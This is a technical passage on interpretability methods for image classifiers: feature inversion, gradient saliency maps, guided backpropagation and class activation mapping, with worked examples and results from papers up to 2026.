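The second term, the α-norm, keeps pixel values from becoming extreme. $x_p$ is the difference between pixel value $p$ and the mean, and $\alpha$ is 6, so a pixel twice as far from the mean adds 64 times as much to the penalty. The third term, total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. These two penalties form an image prior, a rough assumption about what photographs look like, and the factors $\lambda_\alpha$ and $\lambda_V$ set its strength.

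The exponent $\beta$ determines how the search fills gaps. Suppose a code fixes the outer two of three pixels in a row at 0 and 4 and leaves the middle one free. With $\beta = 1$, the penalty is 4 whether the middle value is 0 (0 + 4) or 2 (2 + 2), so an abrupt change is penalized no more than a gradual one. With $\beta = 2$, the penalty is 16 for the abrupt change and 8 for the gradual one. Pooling and strides leave gaps of this kind, and Mahendran and Vedaldi found isolated spikes in their reconstructions with $\beta = 1$. Setting $\beta$ to 2 removed the spikes but softened the edges.

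The search starts from random noise. As in activation maximisation, it follows the gradient with respect to the pixels in small steps, but here the steps are meant to lower $E$. Each step also adds nine tenths of the previous step, a standard technique called momentum. After a few hundred steps, the step size drops tenfold, and the search continues until it converges.

### Results on 100 photographs

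Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed 100 ImageNet validation photographs from the output of each of the 20 processing steps in a close copy of AlexNet. They measured the distance between the reconstruction's features and the original photograph's features, then divided it by the average distance between the features of two different photographs. Another photograph picked at random would therefore have an expected error of 100%.

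| Inverted layer | Weak smoothing ($\lambda_V$ = 0.5) | Medium (5) | Strong (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layer 1 | 10.0% | 20.2% | 40.8% |
| Convolutional layer 3 | 14.5% | 14.4% | 25.6% |
| Convolutional layer 5 | 12.6% | 15.4% | 25.7% |
| First fully connected layer | 12.4% | 14.2% | 18.6% |
| Last layer (class scores) | 5.3% | 5.9% | 8.5% |

They chose weak smoothing for the early layers, medium for the middle ones and strong for the last eight steps, partly by judging which pictures looked most meaningful. With these choices, the error exceeded 20% at only four of the 20 steps and was 8.5% at the last layer.

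Reconstructions from the convolutional layers were nearly photographic but grew fuzzier with depth. Those from the fully connected layers contained parts similar to those in the photograph, but in a different arrangement. For example, the reconstruction of a flamingo photograph showed several flamingos and pieces of flamingo at different positions and sizes. The error measures differences between features instead of pixels, so an image with everything in the wrong place can still have a low error.

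### Why several images fit one code

The hidden units $a_1 = \max(0, 3x_1 - x_2)$ and $a_2 = \max(0, x_1 - 2x_2)$ from the earlier gradient example give the inputs (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 7) the same code, (2, 0), because the ReLU discards how far below zero the second unit was. The total variation prior favours (1, 1), where the two pixels are equal, even if the original was (2, 4). The prior therefore determines which of the images with the same code is reconstructed.

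Mahendran and Vedaldi used this ambiguity to study invariance by comparing several reconstructions from the same code. The code probably determines what the reconstructions have in common, and it changes little with whatever differs between them. The position and size of objects varied more in reconstructions from deeper layers.

Weak smoothing lowered the error at the last layer to 5.3%, but the images barely resembled photographs. The network thus assigns almost the same 1,000 scores to a photograph and to a pattern that no person would recognise. The natural look of the published reconstructions comes largely from the prior. Mahendran and Vedaldi also concluded that the network captures only a sketch of each object, because the deepest reconstructions lack detail. That inference is weaker, since strong smoothing also removes detail.

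### Training a second network to invert the first

Dosovitskiy and Brox replaced the search with a second network $f$, which takes a code and returns an image. They trained it on ImageNet photographs and their codes to minimise the squared difference between the original pixels and the predicted ones. The best possible prediction under this measure is the average of all the natural images that share the code, weighted by how likely each one is:

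$$f(\Phi_0) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,x \mid \Phi(x) = \Phi_0\,\big]$$

If a pixel is 0 in half of those images and 200 in the other half, predicting 100 gives a squared error of 100² = 10,000 every time. Predicting 200 gives an error of 0 half the time and 40,000 the other half, or 20,000 on average. The network therefore predicts grey, and the reconstruction is blurred wherever the code doesn't determine the pixel values.

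Each layer needs its own inversion network, which takes a long time to train. Once trained, the network reconstructs an image in about 5 milliseconds, compared with 6 seconds for the search. The method needs no gradients from the network under study.

The blurry reconstructions from AlexNet's last layer had the right colours and showed the rough positions of objects. Mahendran and Vedaldi's varied reconstructions had lost both, and had therefore exaggerated the network's invariance. Presumably the information about colour and position was such a small part of the code that the search could stop after matching the rest.

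A trained inversion network can also add information that the code lacks. Dosovitskiy and Brox computed HOG, an older hand-designed description of the edge directions in an image, from greyscale photographs and trained a network to invert it. The network still often coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly, because it had learned their usual colours. A green lawn in a reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a layer preserved the lawn's colour.

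Their experiment with an apple is better evidence. They changed the hue of a red apple to green and to blue, and recovered the colour from the class scores each time. A network that relied on what apples usually look like would not have produced a blue apple.

To test how the codes store this information, they replaced every non-zero activation in the first fully connected layer with the same positive number. The reconstruction hardly changed, so almost all the recoverable information lay in which units were non-zero. To estimate how much information AlexNet had lost by learning to classify, they also trained its own weights on the reconstruction task. The reconstructions from the higher layers improved greatly, and those from the fifth convolutional layer became almost perfect.

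### Sharper reconstructions

An average of many images is not necessarily an image that the network would give the same code. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, trained a generator $G$ with three losses:

$$L = \lambda_{\text{feat}} \|C(G(\Phi_0)) - C(x)\|^2 - \lambda_{\text{adv}} \log D(G(\Phi_0)) + \lambda_{\text{img}} \|G(\Phi_0) - x\|^2$$

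The first loss compares features of the generated image and the original, computed by a network $C$. Features from AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer worked best. The second loss uses a discriminator $D$, a network that learns at the same time to tell real photographs from generated ones and outputs the probability that an image is real. The third is the earlier pixel loss.

Removing one loss at a time showed what each contributed. With the pixel loss alone, the images were blurred. Adding the discriminator made them sharp, but the objects no longer corresponded to those in the photograph. Without the discriminator, the feature and pixel losses produced noisy images, for the same reason that Mahendran and Vedaldi needed a prior. The pixel loss mainly made training more stable.

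Each pair in the table gives the error in pixels, then the error in the code, both relative to the average distance between two photographs.

| Method | Convolutional layer 5 | First fully connected layer | Second fully connected layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahendran and Vedaldi | 71% / 19% | 80% / 19% | 82% / 16% | 84% / 9% |
| Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2015 (pixels only) | 35% | 51% | 56% | 58% |
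| Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2016 | 43% / 37% | 55% / 48% | 61% / 45% | 63% / 29% |

The search matches the code at the last layer to within 9%, but its pixels are nearly as far from the original as a random photograph's. A generator trained with only the pixel loss gets closer to the original's pixels but matches the code less well. At the first fully connected layer, its pixel error was 46% and its code error 79%, so AlexNet processed the blurred average very differently from the original photograph. "Inverting a layer" can therefore mean either finding an image with the right code or recovering the original image, and a method that is good at one may be bad at the other.

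### Image encoders in 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly studies image encoders, networks that turn images into features for other systems. The main changes are in the generators and the uses of inversion.

*FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) fed a classifier's last feature maps into a pretrained diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture step by step. SwinV2, a vision transformer, gave the generated image the same top label as the original in 81% of 10,000 cases, and the older ResNet-50 did so in 63%. When each feature map was first averaged to a single number, agreement fell to 23% for SwinV2 and 22% for ResNet-50, and the pictures lost the layout of the scene.

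A matching label does not establish that the generator recovered the particular photograph, however. Given only the name of a class, the same generator produced images that ResNet-50 labeled correctly 68% of the time, a higher rate than with the feature maps.

The newest generators make invented detail a more serious problem. In *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026) predict the average image for a set of features and how much the possible images vary around it. They then draw a random starting point from that range, and a generator guided by the features turns it into a finished picture. On five encoders, including ConvNeXt and DINOv3, a separate model, CLIP, gave 79 to 81% of the recovered images the same class as the originals. But the generator may have invented a sharp detail such as a whisker. The blur in the 2015 reconstructions showed which details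 the features did not determine, but with the newer images one has to compare several samples to find out. Perera and colleagues also note that research on reconstruction has largely moved from interpretability to privacy, because a camera that sends features instead of images may still reveal the scene.

*Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) returned to the plain pixel loss to compare encoders. SigLIP and SigLIP2 have the same architecture, but SigLIP learned only to match images with captions, while SigLIP2 also learned tasks such as writing captions and filling in hidden parts of images. Images reconstructed from SigLIP2's features were closer to the originals at all four resolutions tested. The two encoders' training data also differed somewhat, so the extra tasks may not explain the whole gap. Allakhverdov and colleagues also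 swapped red and blue in the reconstruction by multiplying the feature vector at every position by one fixed matrix.

Many images can share the same features in a layer, and a single image can also be recovered from many altered versions of its features. *Readout Representation* (Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani, 2025) added noise to the features of 64 images before inverting them. In the lower layers of VGG19, a convolutional classifier, the images could still be recovered closely after the correlation between the original and noisy features had dropped to 0.3.

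### Retained and used information

Dosovitskiy and Brox's work on the last layer shows that a layer can retain image information that the classifier doesn't use to choose its top label. They reconstructed photographs once from only the five largest class scores and once from all the others. The smaller scores contributed more to the reconstruction, although they are too small to affect the top label.

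In the coloured apple example, recovering the blue from the class scores showed that the network had retained the hue, but not that the network used this information. Its predictions changed with the apple's colour, which is evidence that it did.

A layer can also contain information in a form that a classifier cannot easily use. *Super-Resolution in The Right Latent Space*, a 2026 paper on restoring image detail, compared the 24 layers of DINOv3-L. From the first layer to the last, reconstruction quality fell from 40.95 to 28.09 decibels, a roughly nineteenfold rise in squared pixel error. Over the same layers, the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the features rose from 6.5% to 83.6%. The reconstructions came from small decoders fitted to a few images, so the trend is more informative than the exact values.

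Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, produced a separate picture for each channel in the last convolutional stage of four networks. The method needs the original photograph as well as the layer's features, because it passes calibrated gradients back through the network at that photograph. The pictures from single channels retained the whole scene, including the background. When Shu multiplied each picture by the classifier's weight for the predicted class and added them together, the sum concentrated on the object.

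This can happen through cancellation. Suppose one channel's picture has a strength of 5 on the background and 6 on a bird, and another channel's picture has strengths of 5 and 2. With weights of 1 and −1, the weighted sum is 0 on the background and 4 on the bird, even though both channels retained the background.

Testing directly whether a network uses particular features requires changing them and measuring the effect on the output. In *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, Shu (2026) visualized groups of features and separately intervened on the same groups inside the network. Intervening on groups chosen for their support of the prediction reduced the prediction's margin over the alternatives more than intervening on random groups did, in all 48 combinations of model, layer and group size.

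## Gradient maps and guided backpropagation

An occlusion map takes hundreds of runs of the network because each run tests a single region. Computing the gradient of a class score with respect to the image takes only one forward and one backward pass, and gives the effect of a very small change to each pixel. Simonyan and colleagues turned this gradient into a saliency map in 2013. Their maps were noisy. Guided backpropagation later produced much cleaner ones by changing how the backward signal passes through a ReLU, but this also removed most of the information about the class from the maps.

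### The gradient as a saliency map

Simonyan and colleagues began with a linear classifier, $S_c(x) = w_c^\top x + b_c$, where the size of each weight shows how strongly the corresponding pixel influences the score. A deep network is not linear, but close to a particular photograph $x_0$ it behaves almost as if it were:

$$S_c(x) \approx S_c(x_0) + w^\top (x - x_0), \qquad w = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\bigg|_{x_0}$$

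The gradient $w$ takes the place of the weights. A colour photograph has three gradient values at each pixel, one per colour channel $u$, and the map keeps the largest in absolute size:

$$M_{ij} = \max_u |w_{i,j,u}|$$

If the gradients at a pixel are 0.2 for red, −0.7 for green and 0.1 for blue, the map shows 0.7. Because the map discards the sign, it doesn't show that more green at that pixel would lower the class score.

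Simonyan and colleagues produced their published maps by averaging the results from ten cropped and mirrored copies of each photograph. They also used the maps for weakly supervised localisation. Because a map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object, they added a segmentation step that spread the marked area to neighbouring pixels of similar colour.

### What a large gradient means

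In a gradient map, a pixel is bright if the score is sensitive to small changes in its value. This sensitivity differs from the pixel's contribution to the score. In a linear model, for example, a pixel with the value 0 contributes nothing, but it can still be bright in the map if its weight is large.

In a linear model, multiplying the gradient by the pixel value gives the pixel's contribution to the output, but the product depends on how the software encodes images. With a weight of 3, a black pixel gets 0 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and −3 if they run from −1 to 0. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compared two networks that differed only in such a shift and always gave the same output. The networks had identical plain gradient maps but different maps of gradient times input.

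A small gradient doesn't prove that a pixel is unimportant either. Suppose the score for "dog" depends on the strength $x$ of the evidence for fur:

$$S = 10 - \max(0,\; 10 - 4x)$$

At $x = 2$ the score is 8 and the gradient is 4. At $x = 5$ the score has levelled off at 10 and the gradient is 0, so the map leaves the fur dark, although the score would fall to 0 without it. Sarpong and Commey attribute this problem, called saturation, to evaluating the gradient in a region where it is locally uninformative. Gradient maps therefore violate the sensitivity axiom, which requires an input to receive a non-zero value if changing it alone from a reference value changes the output. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) notes that the deconvnet and guided backpropagation violate it too.

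The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches gradient maps but describes them as noisy. One likely cause is that the gradient jumps whenever a ReLU switches on or off. In the two-unit network used earlier to explain backpropagation, with $x_2$ fixed at 1, the gradient for $x_1$ jumps from 6 to 11 when $x_1$ reaches 2 and the second unit switches on. AlexNet has 290,400 ReLUs in its first layer alone, so two photographs that look the same can have noticeably different gradients.

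### Scores that share a hidden term

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, found a problem with using class scores at all. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Anyone can therefore add the same function $g(x)$ to every score without changing a single probability:

$$\tilde S_c(x) = S_c(x) + g(x), \qquad \frac{\partial \tilde S_c}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial g}{\partial x}$$

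If $g$ is a large multiple of the brightness of the top left pixel, that pixel dominates the map for every class, but the classifier's answers stay the same. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrated such an alteration on VGG19. The altered network's maps were strongly distorted when computed from scores and unchanged when computed from probabilities. (The demonstration used Grad-CAM, but the argument is the same for pixel gradients.)

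The score for "dog" can contain a term that is shared by all classes and so doesn't affect the decision, which makes the choice between scores and probabilities less clear than it first seemed. Taking the gradient of a difference, such as $S_{\text{dog}} - S_{\text{cat}}$, cancels the shared term, but it explains only why the network prefers one class to the other.

Ordinary training doesn't deliberately add such a function, and the resulting gradient maps tend to mark the object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the scores also reflect how typical an image is of its class, and that the gradients carry this information. When they trained an 18-layer network to strengthen this property, its gradients became more structured; when they weakened it, the gradients became less structured. A gradient map may therefore look sensible partly for reasons unrelated to how the network separates the classes.

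### Do large gradients mark the useful pixels?

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, used four image datasets to test whether large gradients mark useful pixels. They ranked each image's pixels by gradient size. They then made two versions of each dataset, one with only the top-ranked pixels and one with only the bottom-ranked pixels, and trained a new network on each version. If large gradients do mark useful pixels, the network trained on the top-ranked pixels should be more accurate.

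A small fully connected network trained on photographs of house numbers passed at every fraction of pixels tested, but other networks with standard training could fail badly. Networks with adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause misclassification, passed fairly consistently.

Shah and colleagues also built images in which they knew which pixels a network should use, since real photographs come with no such record. Each image had two blocks stacked in random order. One contained a handwritten digit that determined the class, and the other contained a fixed pattern with no information. Gradients of standard networks marked both blocks. The networks had learned from other images that a digit could appear in either position.

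That result fits the definition of a gradient, because turning part of the uninformative block into a piece of a digit might well change the score. A gradient map can therefore mark places where evidence could appear as well as where it already does.

### Three rules for the ReLU

Simonyan and colleagues compared their method with the deconvnet layer by layer and found that both treat convolutions and max pooling the same way and differ only at the ReLU. Let $y$ be the ReLU's input in the forward pass, $R$ the signal that reaches it from above in the backward pass, and $T$ the signal that continues downwards. The bracket $[\,\cdot\,]$ equals 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise.

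$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{gradient:} \quad & T = R\,[y > 0] \\
\text{deconvnet:} \quad & T = R\,[R > 0] \\
\text{guided backpropagation:} \quad & T = R\,[y > 0]\,[R > 0]
\end{aligned}
$$

Applied to four units, the rules give:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input $y$ | 2 | −1 | 3 | −4 |
| Backward signal $R$ | −1 | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Gradient | −1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
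| Deconvnet | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

Unit 2 was off, so a tiny change to the photograph could not affect the score through it, but the deconvnet still passes its signal of 2. Unit 1 was on, and raising its activation would lower the score. The gradient keeps this negative effect, but the deconvnet and guided backpropagation discard it.

Discarding negative signals can make a pixel look important when its effects cancel out. Suppose a pixel feeds only unit 1, with a weight of 3, and unit 3, with a weight of 2. Its gradient is 3 × (−1) + 2 × 1.5 = 0, because brightening the pixel raises the score through unit 3 as much as it lowers it through unit 1. Guided backpropagation discards the negative term and gives the pixel 2 × 1.5 = 3.

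### Why Springenberg and colleagues changed the rule

Springenberg and colleagues wanted to see what units responded to in their network, which used convolutions that move two cells at a time instead of max pooling. The network's top-1 error on ImageNet was 41.2%, close to AlexNet's 40.7%, though it had about a sixth as many weights.

Without switches, the deconvnet had shown nothing recognisable in the higher layers. Backpropagation still uses some information about the photograph, because it depends on which ReLUs were on. Springenberg and colleagues combined this information with the deconvnet's rule of dropping negative signals, reasoning that those signals belong to units that reduce the activation they were trying to picture.

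"Striving for Simplicity: The All Convolutional Net" compared all three rules on the same network, replacing its strides with 2 by 2 max pooling after training to obtain switches. In the highest layers, guided backpropagation produced much sharper pictures than the other two rules and worked equally well with and without switches, while the deconvnet failed completely without them.

Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged that adding pooling to a finished network might have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage, so they repeated the comparison on a version of AlexNet that had max pooling from the start. Guided backpropagation again produced cleaner pictures. But the researchers judged all these pictures by eye and did not test whether sharper pictures represented the unit more accurately.

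### Almost the same picture for every class

In *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi treated the three rules as members of one family. They built eight backward networks by combining four ways of handling the ReLU with two ways of handling max pooling, and applied all eight to a photograph of a trilobite. The outlines of objects appeared only when the backward pass set negative signals to zero. Using the record of which ReLUs were active in the forward pass made the pictures sharper still, while the max-pooling switches helped only slightly.

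They then changed only the unit to be explained, keeping the photograph, the ReLU record and the switches fixed. They started the backward pass from the most active unit, from another unit chosen at random, and from a random positive mixture of all units. The results barely differed in AlexNet's last layer, so the picture came mostly from the photograph's forward pass through the network rather than from the choice of unit.

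This weakens the case for using such pictures to describe a unit. Zeiler and Fergus chose photographs that strongly activated the unit, so the photographs already carried information about it. A projection that would look much the same for another unit adds little to that information.

Mahendran and Vedaldi reported the same weakness for the plain gradient, but Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) found otherwise in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They computed maps of a tabby cat from VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional classifier, for the top class and several random classes. The gradient map changed greatly from class to class, while the deconvnet and guided maps stayed almost the same.

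Both findings could be right. The same ReLUs are active for every class, so the gradients for two classes pass back through the same units and may be strong in the same part of the photograph, but their individual pixel values can still be very different. Mahendran and Vedaldi looked at the general appearance of a few maps, whereas Nie and colleagues also measured pixel-by-pixel differences over 10,000 images. The average distance between maps for two random classes was much larger for the gradient than for either of the other rules.

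That distance was also large in a VGG-16 with random weights, which has learned nothing about any class. A large distance therefore shows that the gradient map depends on the chosen score, but not that the map marks evidence for the class.

### Why guided backpropagation returns the image

Nie and colleagues explained the clean pictures by analysing a network with random weights. It has three layers: the image, a convolutional layer with a ReLU, and the class scores. With $y_j$ for the $j$-th patch of the image, $w_i$ for the $i$-th filter and $V^c_{ij}$ for the weight that connects a hidden unit to class $c$, the score is

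$$S_c = \sum_j \sum_i V^c_{ij}\, \max(0,\; w_i^\top y_j)$$

For each patch, guided backpropagation adds up the filters that were active and have a positive class weight:

$$g_j = \sum_i \max(0,\, V^c_{ij})\; [\,w_i^\top y_j > 0\,]\; w_i$$

Random filters point in all directions, but only those within 90 degrees of the patch's direction are active. When the active filters are added up, their components perpendicular to the patch cancel, so the sum points towards the patch.

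A two-pixel patch with the values (2, 0) illustrates this. The example network has two copies of each of the filters (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). In each pair, one copy is connected to the class with a weight of 1 and the other with a weight of −1. Only the copies of (1, 1) and (1, −1) are active.

| Rule | What it adds up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Active filters, one copy added and one subtracted | (0, 0) |
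| Deconvnet | All four filters, active or not | (0, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (2, 0) |

In this example, the two copies of each filter cancel out, so the class score is 0 whatever the patch contains. Guided backpropagation still returns the patch exactly. In a real random network the cancellation is incomplete, so the gradient and the deconvnet give random noise instead of zeros.

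For $N$ filters with random weights of standard deviation $\sigma$, the general result is

$$\frac{g_j}{N} \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2\pi}\, \frac{y_j}{\|y_j\|}$$

The right-hand side contains the patch but no class weights, so putting all the patches back in place gives approximately the original image for any class.

The proof assumes that all weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero, that the number of filters is large, and that every patch has the same length $\|y_j\|$. It also ignores the image's borders. If the lengths differ, faint patches are stronger relative to the others in the recovered image than in the original.

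### Filters and pooling

The number of filters needed grows roughly as $p/\epsilon^2$, where $p$ is the number of weights in a filter and $\epsilon$ the permitted error. A 3 by 3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights, so an error of 0.1 requires a few thousand filters at most. A fully connected unit that takes in a whole 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 weights, so the same error requires about 15 million units.

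Experiments showed the same difference. Guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat in a convolutional network with 256 random filters of 7 by 7 pixels, but noise in a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units. Even when the image was reduced to 64 by 64 pixels and the fully connected network had 70,000 hidden units, it gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters. The small size of convolutional filters is therefore part of why guided maps look so good.

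Max pooling explains why the deconvnet also produces clear pictures in practice. The largest value in a pooling region usually comes from an active unit, and the switch sends the backward signal only to that unit. Most inactive filters drop out of the sum, which leaves nearly the same filters that guided backpropagation would use. When Nie and colleagues added max pooling to their random network, the deconvnet produced a recognisable image instead of noise.

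The match is imperfect, because an active unit is not selected when a neighbour is more active, and an entire region can be inactive. They suggest that this mismatch may cause the texture-like patterns in deconvnet pictures. In a VGG-16 with random weights, both methods reproduced the photograph in fine detail.

### From random to trained networks

The theorem does not apply directly to a trained network because, Nie and colleagues argue, training leaves gaps in the directions its filters cover. First-layer filters mostly detect edges, for example, so a patch without edges may activate none of them and disappear from the visualization. Later layers remove more patches. The result is a partial copy of the image, with clear outlines and little background.

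Their explanation of why this copy is the same for every class is less rigorous. They compared the weights of two units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer, found similar distributions, and concluded that any two units in that layer give almost the same backward picture. But two units with the same distribution of weights can have their large weights in different positions. The experiments are stronger evidence that the copy is the same for every class.

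In one of them, they altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably. The guided and deconvnet maps hardly changed even though the label did, which suggests that they partially copy the photograph rather than explain the label.

Another experiment located the source of the guided picture. Once the convolutional layers had their trained weights, it made almost no difference whether the fully connected layers had trained or random ones. (Tests on randomised networks later became a standard check on saliency maps.)

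### Negative signals carry the class

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found the same weakness in a wider group of methods that modify backpropagation. Several of these use the *z*⁺ rule, which divides a unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions and ignores the negative ones. Under this rule, each layer multiplies the backward signal by a matrix with no negative entries.

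Repeated multiplication by such matrices pulls different signals into line. Suppose two classes start with the signals (1, 0) and (0, 1), and every layer applies

$$\begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{bmatrix}$$

After one layer the signals are (2, 1) and (1, 2), after two they are (5, 4) and (4, 5), and after three they are (14, 13) and (13, 14). Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, rises from 0 to 0.80, then 0.98, then 0.997. Saliency maps are rescaled for display, so the maps for the two classes look practically the same. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long enough chain of non-negative matrices always makes the signals point in nearly the same direction.

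The proof doesn't cover guided backpropagation or the deconvnet, which keep the filters' negative weights and remove only negative signals. Sixt and colleagues therefore tested these methods by sending pairs of random signals back through VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on 200 photographs and measuring how closely each pair aligned. The cosine similarity reached at least 0.99 with both methods, as it did with nearly every other modified rule.

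The exception was DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those for a reference image and lets positive and negative relevance influence each other during the backward pass. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT's signals aligned too. The negative signals that make gradient maps hard to read thus seem to carry much of the information that distinguishes one class from another.

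They suggest two reasons why few people had noticed. Most ImageNet photographs contain one main object, so users rarely needed to ask for a second class. And when a map looked wrong, they could easily blame the network.

### What guided maps are still good for

Guided maps can separate an object from its background. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that both gradient and guided maps highlight whatever foreground object the network has detected, regardless of the class requested. They used these maps to initialize a segmentation program, which outlined objects about as well as a method trained with far more annotation. The deconvnet's maps did little better than a fixed blob in the middle of the image.

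Guided backpropagation maps can also add fine detail to a coarse, class-specific map from another method. Guided Grad-CAM, for instance, multiplies the two maps together.

Sixt and colleagues add that a class-insensitive map may be good enough when the evidence is local and nothing in the image supports a competing class. They give the example of brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease, which affects the whole brain. Guided backpropagation is still used in medicine. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) applied it to a network that detects a heart-rhythm disorder, producing a separate map for each class score. Readers can compare these maps across classes. If the maps are nearly identical, they show which parts of the recording the network responds to, but not why it chose one diagnosis over another.

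Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) defend guided maps on different grounds in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They extend the image-recovery theorem to other modified rules and to any random weights that favour no direction. They argue that a guided map shows the information from the image that the network uses, and that critics were wrong to read it as a score of each pixel's importance. But a random network returns nearly the whole image even though its answers are meaningless, so it is safer to say that the map shows which information reaches the active units.

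The maps can help trace an error. VGG-16 misclassified a photograph of a loupe, a small magnifying glass, as a bathtub. Zheng and colleagues started the backward pass from the activations of successively higher layers and compared the resulting maps. Colour and background faded with depth, while a drain and a human figure became more prominent, which suggests how the network arrived at "tub".

They also fed guided maps back into a network as if the maps were photographs. With a ResNet-18 trained on small images in ten classes, only some maps preserved the evidence for the original decision. The network's original answers were more often correct when the map preserved this evidence.

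## Class activation mapping (CAM)

Class activation mapping (CAM), the method of Zhou and colleagues, produces coarse maps that differ from class to class, unlike the sharp pictures from guided backpropagation, which hardly change with the class. CAM adds up the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, weighting each by the classifier's weight for that class, and sends no signal back to the pixels.

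### Splitting the class score into cells

CAM needs a network with a particular ending. After the last convolutional layer comes global average pooling, which replaces each feature map by the mean of its values. A single linear layer then multiplies each mean by a weight and adds up the products to give each class score. With $w_k^c$ for the weight that connects map $k$ to class $c$, Zhou and colleagues write the score as

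$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \sum_{i,j} \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}$$

The left-hand sum pools each map and then applies the weights. Exchanging the two sums applies the weights first and adds up the cells last. The inner sum on the right is the class activation map:

$$M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}, \qquad S_c = \sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij}$$

Each cell of the map holds its own share of the class score, and the shares add up to the whole.

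Zhou and colleagues describe the pooling as an average, but their formula adds the values without dividing by the number of cells, $Z$. Dividing by $Z$ would make the score the mean of the map's cells instead of their total. The factor $1/Z$ is the same for every cell and class, so the pictures look the same either way. They also set the linear layer's bias to zero, which had little effect on classification. In a network with a bias, the cells add up to the score minus the bias.

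### A cat and a dog in four cells

Take two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells. The first responds to something in the top left of the photograph and the second to something in the bottom right:

$$A^1 = \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{bmatrix}$$

The weights for the two maps are 1 and −0.5 for "cat", and −0.5 and 1.5 for "dog". The class activation maps are

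$$M^{\text{cat}} = \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad M^{\text{dog}} = \begin{bmatrix} -2 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{bmatrix}$$

The cat map adds up to 3 and the dog map to 1, so the network predicts "cat". The top left cell supports "cat" and counts against "dog", and the bottom right cell does the reverse.

Setting the top left cell to zero in both feature maps would lower the cat score by 4, from 3 to −1. Everything after the last feature maps is linear here, so the map is exact for changes of any size. But it does not show which pixels produced the 4, because that depends on all the convolutional layers below.

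The problem of a term shared by all class scores, which Srinivas and Fleuret raised for gradients, applies here too. Suppose one adds 1 to both classes' weights for the second feature map. The scores become 5 and 3, and the softmax still gives "cat" a probability of 0.88. But the cat map is now

$$\begin{bmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

and marks the bottom right cell as evidence for a cat. Subtracting the dog map from the cat map removes the ambiguity: the result is 6 in the top left and −4 in the bottom right with either set of weights.

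### Enlarging the map

For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the networks that Zhou and colleagues used produce a map of 13 by 13 or 14 by 14 cells. The researchers enlarge this map to the size of the photograph and lay it on top. Software usually fills in the new pixels by interpolation, so a point halfway between a cell of 4 and a cell of 0 gets the value 2. Interpolation gives the highlighted region a smooth outline, which contains no information about the object's edges.

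In a 14 by 14 map, each cell covers a patch of 16 by 16 pixels but depends on a much larger area. Zhou and colleagues added a layer of 3 by 3 filters after AlexNet's layer 5, which widens the receptive field from 163 to 163 + 2 × 16 = 195 pixels. In their version of VGG-16, it grows from 196 to 228 pixels, which is wider than the photograph. The strength of a bright spot over a dog's ear can therefore come partly from the collar or the sofa. In practice, the influential area is smaller. The occlusion measurements described earlier gave about 70 pixels for AlexNet's layer 5 after pooling, which is still more than four times the width of a cell.

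### Global average pooling before CAM

Lin, Chen and Yan (2013) introduced global average pooling in *Network In Network*. Their last convolutional layer had one feature map for each class, and the mean of each map went directly into the softmax. They argued that fully connected layers act as a black box between the feature maps and the class labels, whereas averaging forces each map to correspond to one class. One can then read the map for "car" as the network's confidence at each location that a car is there.

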